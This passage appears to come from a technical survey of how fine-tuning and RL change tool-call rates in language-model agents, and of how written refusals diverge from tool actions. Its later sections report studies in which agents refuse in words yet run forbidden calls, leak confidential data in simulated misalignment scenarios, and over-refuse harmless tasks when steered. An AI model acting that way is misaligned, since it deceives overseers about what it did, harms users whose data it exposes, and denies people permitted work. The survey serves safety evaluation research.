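The benefit of tools can disappear on harder questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, tests GLM-5.1 with and without tools on 656 questions. The model scored 32.5 with tools and 40.2 without for factual content that a good answer must mention. It was also no better with tools at citing real supporting evidence (17.1 against 19.3), where searching should have helped most. If fine-tuning stopped GLM-5.1 from searching on these questions, the missing calls would all be on tasks it can't solve, but they would be weak evidence of suppressed tool use because tools hadn't improved its scores.

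Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing on tasks where they know the tool works. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with easy, medium and hard versions of the same kinds of task. The hard ones involve, for example, trillion-scale arithmetic or facts about invented entities, which no model could have memorised. They told the models that tools were expensive and asked them to use them sparingly. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 17.3 points for each call saved per task on easy tasks, and by 42.4 points on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose by 3.2 points per saved call on easy tasks and fell by only 0.5 on hard ones.

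The same instruction therefore suppressed tool calls that the smaller model needed, but mostly removed unnecessary ones in the larger model. The smaller model's large performance drop on "easy" tasks also suggests that it couldn't reliably solve many of them without tools, which is a reason to define the groups separately for each model.

### Learning to see or learning to zoom

MED's main experiment applied the paired test throughout RL. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been explicitly trained to use a zoom tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. The training set contained about 15,000 questions about images, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Training ran for 1,600 update steps. Every 80 steps, the researchers tested both models with and without the tool on six benchmarks that require finding small details in images: VStar, two versions of HR-Bench and three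 levels of VisualProbe.

| | Qwen2.5-VL, before and after | Qwen3-VL, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 48.4% to 63.4% | 53.0% to 69.3% |
| Tool-available accuracy | 41.9% to 65.4% | 61.2% to 74.2% |
| Gap, in points | −6.4 to +2.0 | +8.3 to +4.9 |
| Tasks failed alone that a call rescued | 9.7% to 13.2% | 41.1% to 36.6% |
| Tasks solved alone that a call spoiled | 39.8% to 4.4% | 15.7% to 6.8% |

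The last two rows give quality, so they cover only tasks on which the model made a call.

Most of the improvement has little to do with using the tool. Qwen2.5-VL improved by 23.4 points with the tool available, and 15.0 of those points also appeared without it. Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool than with it. The researchers attribute roughly 30% of the total change in accuracy over training to the tool for Qwen2.5-VL and 21% for Qwen3-VL, counting both rises and falls. A model trained without tools ended with about the same tool-free accuracy as the tool-trained Qwen2.5-VL (64.4% against 63.6% in that comparison). This is evidence against extending Kim and colleagues' scaffolding account to this case.

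Training changed tool use mainly by reducing the damage it did. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL's tool calls spoiled about four in ten of the answers it could get right alone, and afterwards they spoiled fewer than one in twenty. Rescues did not improve comparably. Qwen2.5-VL's rescue rate rose from 9.7% to 13.2%, which is well within the confidence intervals, and Qwen3-VL's fell slightly.

Rescue rates are hard to compare over time, because a model fails fewer tasks alone as training proceeds, and those that remain are harder. The researchers therefore also tracked the tasks that each model had failed alone at the start. By the end, calls succeeded much more often on this fixed set, but mostly on tasks that the model had learned to solve alone. On tasks it still failed alone, calls helped only slightly more than before. A developer diagnosing a fall in calls should likewise separate the tasks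 that the model has newly learned to solve from those it still fails.

A rescue doesn't prove that the tool caused the correct answer. Two human judges and a language model examined the 269 call gains at the end of training. The humans and the model agreed that the zoomed image had helped in 93% of Qwen3-VL's cases but only 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The remaining answers may have been correct for other reasons, such as a second chance to reason about the picture. The four terms in MED describe which answers changed, so the cause has to be checked separately.

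The researchers tried adding 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that used the tool, but this didn't solve the problem. Qwen2.5-VL called the tool more often both on tasks it failed without the tool and on tasks it could already solve without it. Call gain and call harm both increased.

### The 370 remaining failures

The researchers examined 370 questions from three of the benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL had failed these questions without the tool both before and after training, and still failed them after training with the tool available. It answered 271 of them without calling the tool and called it on the other 99, which the researchers labelled by hand. In 52 of those 99 cases, the model had zoomed in on the wrong region. In 37 it had found the right region and still answered wrongly, and in the other ten the detail remained too small or ambiguous after zooming.

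A random sample of 100 of the 271 failures without a tool call contained 82 in which the model should have zoomed in. If that share holds for the whole group, the model missed about 222 sensible opportunities to zoom. This strongly suggests suppressed tool use, but at the 13.2% rescue rate in the table, making all 222 calls would have produced only about 29 more correct answers. That estimate is rough because the rate covers all six benchmarks and comes from questions on which the model chose to call the tool. Still, the model zooms in on the wrong place so often that it has more to gain from choosing better regions than from making more calls.

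### Why outcome rewards change the initiation rate

MED's factors describe where calls disappear. The theorem in *PRIOR* gives a reason for it. Hu and colleagues consider a single question and all the rollouts with which a model might respond to it. Each rollout has a probability p and a reward R, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The average reward, A, is the model's accuracy on the question. They assume that training changes each probability at the rate

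dp/dt = (R − A) × p

so correct rollouts become more likely and wrong ones less likely. Let I be the initiation rate, C the accuracy of rollouts with a call, and D the accuracy of rollouts without one. To find how I changes, we add up the equation over all rollouts with a call. Their total probability is I, and the probability of a rollout that has a call and is also correct is I × C, which gives

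dI/dt = IC − AI = I(C − A)

Overall accuracy is A = IC + (1 − I)D, so C − A equals (1 − I)(C − D). Substituting this gives the result:

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

The share of rollouts with a call, I, rises if those rollouts succeed more often than rollouts without one, and falls if they succeed less often. Its rate of change is I(1 − I)(C − D), where C and D are the success rates with and without a call. If I is 0.5, C is 0.4 and D is 0.6, the rate of change is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.05. The factor I(1 − I) makes the change fastest when I is 0.5 and very slow when I is near 0 or 1. A model that has almost stopped calling therefore recovers slowly, even on a question where calls would now help.

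Hu and colleagues also derive that C rises at the rate C(1 − C), whatever happens to initiation. Calls can thus become rarer while the remaining ones succeed more often. Under their theorem, this can happen even on a single question, so the pattern does not by itself show that the model has learned to choose the right questions for its tools.

Under the same assumption, D follows the same equation as C, so whichever starts higher stays higher, and initiation on a given question can only move in one direction. All correct rollouts also grow in proportion to one another, so initiation approaches the initial share of correct rollouts that included a call. In the example, that share is 0.2 / 0.5, so initiation would settle at 40%. A fall to nearly zero on a question where calls sometimes succeed needs another explanation.

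One possible explanation is spillover between questions. The theorem treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so learning not to call a tool on one question can reduce tool calls on others. Hu and colleagues also assume a fixed, finite set of possible rollouts and smooth, continuous training, and they use a simplified version of the GRPO update.

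C and D are restricted to one question, so reading them off a training log can also be misleading. For example, the log might contain 50 attempts at an easy question and 50 at a hard one.

| | Attempts with a call | Attempts without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 10 of 10 correct (100%) | 36 of 40 correct (90%) |
| Hard question | 16 of 40 correct (40%) | 2 of 10 correct (20%) |
| Both together | 26 of 50 correct (52%) | 38 of 50 correct (76%) |

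Calls help on each question, so the theorem predicts that initiation will rise on both. Calls appear to hurt when the two questions are pooled, because the model calls mostly on the hard one. Hu and colleagues therefore warn that accuracy among tool-using rollouts doesn't measure the benefit of the tool. The developer needs either a paired test or C and D for each question, which GRPO's repeated attempts can supply.

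### Three call rates, similar accuracy

Hu and colleagues ran such a test on the three models they had fine-tuned on examples with different numbers of tool calls. After RL, the models had similar accuracy but initiation rates of 75%, 21% and 5%. Their scores without tools show how differently they reached that accuracy.

| Calls per tool-using SFT example | Tool-available accuracy, before and after RL | Tool-free accuracy, before and after RL | Gap after RL, in points |
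|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.3% to 67.7% | 59.7% to 67.7% | 0.0 |
| Two or three | 47.4% to 67.7% | 62.1% to 70.6% | −2.9 |
| Four or more | 43.5% to 66.2% | 63.5% to 68.9% | −2.7 |

Before RL, having tools available lowered the many-call model's score by 20.1 points. RL then raised its tool-available score by 22.8 points, 17.4 of which came from narrowing that gap. On balance, the calls that disappeared had been harmful, as we would expect from the theorem. In MED, by contrast, most of the improvement also appeared in the tool-free test, so neither pattern holds for RL in general.

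The many-call model would have done even better without tools, and its remaining calls probably don't explain the whole gap. It called on only 5.4% of questions, so about half of those calls would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. On ChartQA, which asks questions about charts, it called on 2.2% of questions and lost 2.1 points, so nearly every call would have had to do so. It is more plausible that having tools available also hurt some answers where the model made no call, perhaps because the prompt is then longer and contains extra instructions.

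The one-call model's overall gap is zero, but its results differ between benchmarks. Tools raised its score from 36.0% to 40.8% on CharXiv, which uses charts from scientific papers, and lowered it from 69.0% to 65.6% on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems. Its frequent calls were therefore sometimes useful but not well judged. A developer could reasonably try to reduce calls on the maths problems, but a general penalty on calls might also remove the useful ones on CharXiv.

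Hu and colleagues' filtered version of the many-call model, trained only on the examples with the most reasoning before each call, gives the clearest evidence that tools can help one model and hurt another when both have low call rates. In the training logs, its initiation rate ended at 5.6%, close to the original's 8.0%, and the two models scored almost the same without tools (68.6% and 68.9%). But tools raised the filtered model's score by 1.2 points, with gains on all five benchmarks, and lowered the original's score on all five.

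The difference seems to come from how the models use their tools. With GPT-6.1-Sol as the judge, the filtered model was rated as correctly using the results of 71% of its successful code calls on MathVista, compared with 42% for the original. The judged calls came from different questions for each model, which may explain some of the gap. If the judgements are roughly right, the original model lacked skill in using tool results, and just making it call tools more often would not have helped.

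When Hu and colleagues extended RL to 64 updates, initiation in the original model fell to 0.12%. In the filtered model it fell from 58.5% to 2.9% by step 16, then climbed to 19.1% by step 64, so anyone who had stopped at step 16 would have reported tool-use collapse. Under the theorem, initiation on a single question can't reverse like this, so the reversal must reflect a changing mixture of questions or something the theorem leaves out.

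### Making the model call again

The most direct test for suppressed tool use is to require the model to call the tool and see whether its answers improve. In Wu and colleagues' entity test, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B never searched when it had the choice and scored 0.70, the same as without a search tool. It scored 0.83 when it had to search, so it had been skipping calls that would have helped. GPT-5.5 chose to search on 32% of the questions and scored 0.85. Requiring it to search every time raised its score only to 0.86, so it had almost nothing to gain on average from the extra searches.

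Requiring a call on every question removes the decision altogether. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, instead adjust how inclined a model is to call. As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a list of numbers for every token, known as the residual stream. They ran a few thousand questions through a model and ranked them by the probability that its response would open with a tool call. They then subtracted the average residual stream for the lowest-ranked questions from the average for the highest-ranked. The difference is a direction associated with calling:

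steered activity = original activity + α × direction

A positive α encourages tool calls and a negative α discourages them, without retraining or changing the prompt. Setting α = 2 raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from 7% to 82% when it had a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter available. The model still chose tools sensibly, with all its calls on factual questions going to the search engine and 99% of those on maths problems going to the calculator.

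The factual questions came from PopQA and were about obscure subjects, such as little-known places. Qwen3-4B answered 29% of them correctly without searching and 56% when steered to make about 1.1 searches per question. The added searches were mainly for the more obscure questions, which the model was less likely to know the answers to. Accuracy also rose for the other four models Chen and colleagues tested.

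The restored calls show that Qwen3-4B could still write a valid call, so its low call rate on these questions was not a formatting fault. The calls also improved its answers, so the model had been omitting useful ones. Together, these findings meet the definition of suppressed tool use. Live search raised the number of correct answers by 27 per 100 questions, but the model had got 71 per 100 wrong without it, so most of those failures remained.

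The increase in calls is not enough evidence by itself, because a strong enough push makes almost any model call a tool. At α = 2, four of the five models called a tool on every question, including ones they could already answer. At α = 3, Qwen3-4B began to write malformed calls, and at high settings two of the other models named tools that didn't exist. A developer therefore has to check validity and accuracy at several strengths.

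Chen and colleagues steered models as released, so they did not study one that had stopped calling tools during fine-tuning. A developer could study such a model by steering the fine-tuned checkpoint back to its original call rate and comparing accuracy on tasks it fails without tools. If accuracy recovers, fine-tuning had suppressed useful calls. If the calls return but accuracy doesn't, the model may have lost the ability to use the results, as Hu and colleagues' many-call model apparently did, or the tool may never have helped on those tasks.

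*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives some insight into how a model can keep the ability to call tools without using it. The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb, such as "write" and "discuss". The tool instructions in the prompt made Qwen3-8B likely to call a tool, with an average probability of 85% for neutral requests. Verbs like "discuss" activated internal features that counteracted this tendency, reducing the probability to 0.4%. Adding back the average internal difference between the two kinds of request made the model start a call on every "discuss"-type prompt in the test set, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write"-type prompts.

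The same direction was less effective in long customer-service conversations with many tools. It triggered calls on 70% of the turns where the model would have responded with text, while a random direction of the same size triggered none. Gong and colleagues say that verbs like "discuss" suppress calls internally, but this suppression may well be correct, since a request to discuss some code often needs no tool. They measured whether a call began, not whether it helped, so their results show only that a model that is still able to call tools can skip a call because of an active internal signal against calling.

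Cheng and colleagues restored calls more selectively. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether it needed a tool, then forced a call when the classifier predicted a need and blocked calls when it didn't. For Qwen3-8B on new arithmetic problems, the share of decisions that didn't match the model's actual need fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it fell only from 30.5% to 19.9%. The difficulty of an arithmetic problem is easier to predict than that of a factual question because it depends largely on the length of the numbers.

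Sun and colleagues used a similar classifier to choose the opening words of the response, such as a sentence saying that the model needs a tool. Across their models, this cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%, a much better tradeoff than instructing the models to use tools sparingly. A model can therefore contain usable information about whether it needs a tool and still decide wrongly, so a missing call on a hard task doesn't show that the model classed the task as easy.

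## Refusal in words and refusal in action

A model can also skip a tool call because it has declined the request. Developers take a high refusal rate on harmful requests as a sign that the model won't do harm, and a low rate on harmless requests as a sign that it still does its work. In both cases, they infer what the model does from what it writes. In a chat the two are nearly the same, because any harm would be in the text itself. But a model with tools can write a refusal and run the forbidden command anyway, or fail at a harmful task that it never refused.

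### When refusals and harmful actions rise together

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, used SFT to turn chat models into agents, training some on ordinary web tasks and others on ordinary coding tasks. None of the training examples were intentionally harmful. To test the web agents, they built WebDojo, a set of simulated websites, and gave each agent 63 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods. One rule checked the page's address and contents to decide whether the agent had completed the task, and another detected refusals by searching the agent's response for phrases such as "I can't". The coding agents were tested on 2,085 tasks from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky operations such as deleting a critical system file.

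The table shows results before and after fine-tuning. The last column comes from separate benchmarks of harmless tasks. The "neither" column is what remains after subtracting the refused and completed harmful tasks, assuming that no task counted as both.

| Model and tasks | Harmful, refused | Harmful, completed | Harmful, neither | Harmless, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 31.8% to 7.9% | 23.8% to 61.9% | 44.4% to 30.2% | 2.4% to 22.4% |
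| GLM-4-9B, web | 3.2% to 4.8% | 27.0% to 54.0% | 69.8% to 41.3% | 5.5% to 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.2% to 12.7% | 14.3% to 57.1% | 82.5% to 30.2% | 3.0% to 7.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 40.1% to 37.0% | 30.1% to 42.0% | 29.9% to 21.0% | 41.1% to 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 19.9% to 3.2% | 50.2% to 77.8% | 29.9% to 19.0% | 50.8% to 83.9% |

For Llama, refusals fell and harmful completions rose, so the refusal rate correctly indicated that the model had become less safe. The fine-tuned Qwen model refused four times as many harmful tasks as before but also completed four times as many, so a developer who looked only at refusals would have wrongly concluded that it had become safer. For GLM and GPT-4o-mini, refusals hardly changed while harmful completions rose by 27 and 12 points.

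Before fine-tuning, Qwen may have been too incompetent to do much harm. Of the 63 tasks, the original model refused two and completed nine, so it failed at the other 52 without refusing. The fine-tuned model refused eight and completed 36. At most two of the newly completed tasks were ones the original model had refused, so at least 25 were ones it had failed at, and lost refusals can't explain the rise. The original Qwen also completed only 3% of ordinary web tasks, which is consistent with a lack of ability, although those tasks are much harder than WebDojo's, none of which needs more than five steps.

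The missing measurement is the original model's completion rate on WebDojo's harmless tasks. In a later experiment on part of the benchmark, the fine-tuned Qwen completed 57.1% of the harmful tasks and 75.5% of the harmless ones, a harmful-to-harmless ratio of about 0.76. If the original model had the same ratio, its 14.3% on harmful tasks would imply about 19% on harmless ones. A measured rate near 19% would suggest that training had changed only Qwen's skill. A much higher rate would mean that the original model had been avoiding harmful tasks in some way the refusal rule missed, for example by navigating the site aimlessly.

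Llama's refusals fell from 20 to five, and its completions rose from 15 to 39. Even if it now completed all 20 tasks it used to refuse, at least four of the new completions would be tasks it had previously failed.

A refusal rate works better for models that already have the skills to do harm. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), safety training cut harmful compliance from 64–78% to 9–16% across five categories of harmful agent tasks, while valid refusals rose from 9–22% to 78–84%. Before training, only 11–14% of tasks ended in neither harmful compliance nor a valid refusal, compared with 82.5% for Qwen on WebDojo. When nearly every task ends in one or the other, the refusal rate gives a close estimate of the harmful compliance rate.

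### What a falling refusal rate leaves open

A model that refuses less may have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but act on the difference less often. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares these possibilities in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. All the training data were harmless, yet 84 versions complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original models.

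Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the distance between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the models that refused less, and to 87% in the others. The distinction was therefore still present when the models that refused less read the request, but it was weaker when they began to respond.

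Hahm and colleagues found something similar in their web agents. Phrases such as "hacking tools" in a task still produced a strong harmfulness signal, but the signal was negative at the last token before the response. In both studies, the classifier shows what information the model's activity contains, but not whether the model uses it.

Cao and colleagues also found that refusal can vary considerably between training runs. Three runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points, and in one case by 26. A developer who sees refusals fall after one fine-tuning run should repeat the run before attributing the change to the data.

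### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Developers often measure refusal in chat because it is easy to test. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether these refusals carry over to tool calls. They wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version and matching versions for a model with tools. They then used fixed rules to check the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as placing an order without the required approval. The rules raised false alarms on only 1.4–3.4% of runs with harmless requests.

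The table shows how often each model refused the 384 harmful requests in chat and how often it made an unsafe call on the same requests when it had tools. The last column covers only requests that the model refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
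| Command R7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |

Qwen and Llama look equally safe in chat, but the share of refused requests that Qwen still acted on was more than twice Llama's. Command R7B made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so it seems to have done less harm partly because it called tools less often overall.

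In every model, a system prompt that stressed safety reduced the share of refused requests that still led to an unsafe tool call, but not to zero. For Gemma, the share fell from 25% under a neutral prompt to 3% under the safety prompt. For Qwen, it fell from 63% to 39%.

The versions with tools also mentioned specific tools, so Gupta and colleagues can't say whether the tools or the wording made the difference. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by keeping the harmful request fixed and changing its context step by step. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of requests in chat and 96% when the system prompt described it as an agent but gave it no tools. It refused 40% when tools were present but it was instructed to answer in words, and 10% when it was instructed to act. Describing the model as an agent had little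 effect, and most of the drop came from the presence of the tools.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight models, and all of them refused less when told to act, by 16 to 84 percentage points. In that condition, the study measured compliance from the tool calls, so a malformed call could be counted as a refusal. If anything, this makes the measured drop too small. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction in 11 models that handle images and text.

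None of these three studies involved fine-tuning, so they don't show how refusal changes during training. They do show that chat refusals are a poor guide to tool use even before fine-tuning, which is a problem for developers who compare chat refusals before and after it.

### Scoring words and actions in the same run

Even when a developer tests with tools, reporting refusals and harmful actions as separate averages can hide whether the model acted on requests it refused. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests and makes forbidden calls on 50. It may have made the calls only on the requests it didn't refuse, or it may have made them on the same 50 it refused, in which case refusing didn't stop it from acting.

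Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, scored refusal in words and refusal in action on the same run. They counted the runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call but refused the request in its final text. In one example, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried patient records and exported a document. They tested six models in six regulated fields. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, they found 219 such runs, with at least one from every model.

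A model that never refuses scores zero on this measure, even if it makes forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore treat the rate of forbidden calls as the main safety measure and use the overlap to judge how reliable refusals are. They also scored the text only after all the calls had finished, so in some of these runs the model may have looked up private data and then declined to reveal it. That is less harmful than passing the data on, but the model still accessed records it should have left alone.

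### Harm that nobody asked for

A refusal rate can't measure harm that a model starts on its own, because there is no harmful request to refuse. Dixit (2026) studied this kind of harm in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on sets of about 1,000 tool-use examples and testing the resulting models on scenarios from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment suite. In these simulations, the model works for a fictional company and has a chance to leak confidential information.

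Some of the training examples contained harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit made a second set by removing those actions, and generated two more sets that were harmless from the start. The final comparison set was ToolACE, the public tool-use dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | Runs in which the model leaked |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
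| Harmless examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful examples with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful examples | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. More than half of the increase also appeared with Gemini's harmless examples, which means much of it did not depend on harmful intent in the data. Dixit concludes that whatever teaches a model to misbehave can be spread through a whole example instead of being confined to the harmful steps. The experiment doesn't identify what this is, but Dixit suggests the names of the tools or the order of the calls.

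General safety benchmarks would not have revealed the differences, since scores fell by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models. But the leaking rates come from a single prompt, sampled 1,000 times for each model, so the confidence intervals cover only chance variation between samples, not how the rates would change with different wording. The effect also seems narrow. Dixit found no scheming in a separate set of scenarios, and blackmail stayed below 3% for every model.

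### Harm with and without a call

Counting harmful tool calls instead of refusals misses harm that needs no tool. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested seven open models on 296 harmful requests. Each request named a web page that would help with the task, and the model's only tool could fetch that page. GPT-4o judged whether the final response was harmful, and agreed with a human annotator on 86% of a sample of 400.

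Nawal and colleagues split the total harm into two branches:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm, given a call) + P(no call) × P(harm, given no call)

The table gives the two products and their sum for four of the models.

| Model | Harmful requests with a call | Harm after a call | Harm without a call | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 30.4% | 12.2% | 42.6% |
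| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 42.2% | 0.0% | 42.2% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 64.9% | 4.7% | 69.6% |

Mistral-7B is easily the safest of the four models by its tool calls alone, but it answered most of the other requests from memory, and 64.5% of its 273 responses without a call were harmful. Its total number of harmful responses is close to that of Hermes, which called the tool about eleven times as often. Llama called the tool nine times as often as Mistral and gave considerably fewer harmful responses.

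Mistral's low rate of tool calls on harmful requests had little to do with their harmfulness. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful parts of 147 requests with neutral wording, the model still called the tool on only 7.5% of them, although it did so on 95.3% of requests to summarise a page. A developer who took the low rate of harmful calls as evidence of refusal would have misjudged both the model's safety and why it made so few calls.

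Conversely, 33.6% of the harmful calls across the seven models came with a written refusal in the same turn. The figure was zero for Mistral-7B and 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. After its calls, Mistral-Nemo gave a harmful response 86.8% of the time. If both figures cover the same calls, at least a third of those calls had both a written refusal and a harmful final response. Counting refusals would have scored the model as well behaved in all of these cases.

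### Training models to refuse in writing

Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned all seven models on written refusals to see whether the training would carry over to tool calls. The training set contained no tool calls, only 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers. They tested the models on the 296 harmful requests, none of which appeared in training, and on harmless requests to summarise the same web pages.

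| Model | Calls on harmful requests | Calls on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% to 50.7% | 100% to 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% to 29.7% | 99.7% to 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% to 28.4% | 100% to 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% to 28.0% | 100% to 80.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% to 0% | 100% to 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% to 0% | 95.3% to 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% to 99.0% | 99.3% to 100% |

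The first three models made far fewer harmful calls and kept nearly all the harmless ones, as the developers would have wanted. Learning to refuse in words did change what they did, but they still fetched the page for 28% to 51% of harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B also stopped making about a fifth of its harmless calls.

Granite and Mistral-7B stopped making tool calls altogether. Granite's call rate on harmful requests fell from 44.3% to zero, which would be a perfect result on its own, but it is a failure because the model also stopped making calls on harmless requests. The call counts don't show whether the two models refused the harmless requests, which would be over-refusal, answered them without opening the page, or lost the ability to write a valid call. The second possibility is plausible because all 160 training examples, including the harmless ones, showed a response without a tool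 call, and a model can learn to imitate that along with the refusals.

Qwen failed in the opposite way, producing repeated tool-call tokens and calling tools on nearly every request, harmful or not. Hao and colleagues observed a similar formatting collapse in RL, but here the fault raised the number of calls.

Nawal and colleagues describe their training as a pilot, with a single recipe and one run per model. It shows that written refusals can transfer to tool calls in some models, but not how often they would. They report only calls for the fine-tuned models, so the effect on total harm is unknown. If 60% of Llama-3.1-8B's calls still led to a harmful response, as before training, calls would contribute about 30.5 percentage points to its total harm rate after training. Total harm would then be unchanged if 24% of its responses without a call had become harmful. That seems unlikely for a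 model trained to refuse, but scoring the text of those responses would be enough to check.

### The cost of a forced refusal

Hahm and colleagues tried to restore refusals without training, by making every response of the fine-tuned Llama agent begin with "I can't". Their baseline for this experiment differs from the earlier one, so its figures can be compared only with each other.

| | Normal opening | Opening with "I can't" |
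|---|---|---|
| Harmful web tasks refused | 0.0% | 100% |
| Harmful web tasks completed | 76.2% | 0.0% |
| Harmless web tasks completed | 22.4% | 10.3% |
| Harmful coding tasks refused | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| Harmful coding tasks completed | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Harmless coding tasks completed | 84.3% | 46.8% |

The 100% refusal rate on web tasks is weak evidence, because WebDojo counts any response that begins with "I can't" as a refusal, and the responses were forced to begin that way. The fall in completed harmful tasks from 76.2% to zero is real evidence, because the rule for completion is based on the state of the website.

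On coding tasks, the same opening had much less effect. Every response began with a refusal phrase, but only 11.1% counted as refusals, and the agent still completed nearly half of the harmful tasks. The opening also eliminated more than half of the successes on harmless web tasks and 44% of those on harmless coding tasks. For the coding agent, it stopped harmless work more effectively than harmful work.

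Hahm and colleagues then searched for better openings. They had a language model propose sentences, such as a commitment to help with constructive tasks and refuse harmful ones, and scored each on a few harmful and harmless tasks. With the best sentence, Llama's web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks and completed 9.5%. Success on harmless tasks fell by at most 5% across the agents they tested, so a fixed opening doesn't have to cause widespread over-refusal. Because the search scored sentences by whether refusal phrases appeared in the response, it may have favoured sentences that produce those phrases without preventing harmful actions, an example of Goodhart's law. The low completion rate is therefore again more convincing than the high refusal rate.

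Pushing a model's internal activity towards refusal has a similar drawback. Gupta and colleagues found no setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls without also removing much of the harmless tool use or garbling the output.

### Matched harmless requests

Researchers first used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to test for over-refusal in chat. Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest in 2024 to identify what they called exaggerated safety behaviours, and Cui and colleagues introduced the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench in 2025. Tests for agents must also check whether the agent did the work.

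WebDojo contains 70 harmless tasks with instructions similar to those of its harmful ones. For example, one harmful task asks the agent to buy cocaine on a shopping site, and its harmless counterpart asks for bananas. Both tasks use the same site and the same kinds of clicks, so a model that completes the banana task has most of the skills needed for the cocaine task.

Hahm and colleagues used these pairs when they steered the fine-tuned Llama agent towards refusal by changing its internal activity. The table shows three steering strengths.

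| Steering strength | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 6.1% | 73.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 14.3% | 51.0% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 95.9% | 0% | 98.0% |

At strength 20, the agent refuses nearly everything, including harmless tasks, so the problem is obvious. At strength 10, harmful completions fall by almost half and the agent refuses no harmless tasks, but its completion rate on harmless tasks also falls by 22 points. Much of the apparent gain in safety is therefore a loss of competence. Refusal rates don't capture this loss, because an agent that fails a task by clicking the wrong link hasn't refused it.

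The wording can mislead on harmless tasks too. When asked for bananas at strength 20, the agent wrote that it would not search for them in the search bar, then clicked through to the fresh fruit section. Someone who reads only its first sentence could mistake this for a refusal.

How closely the harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones depends on what the developer wants to rule out. Nawal and colleagues used one set that asked for a summary of the same page, which shows whether the model can still call the tool at all. Their second set kept the page and the harmful topic but changed the purpose to something protective or educational, such as checking facts. Before fine-tuning, six of the seven models called the tool on at least 99.7% of requests in the second set, so the topic alone did not prevent calls. The exception was Mistral-7B at 33.4%, consistent with its generally low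 call rate.

The fine-tuning results include only the summary requests, so the three successful models might still refuse a teacher who asks for help explaining the dangers of a drug. Testing them on the second set would show whether they do.

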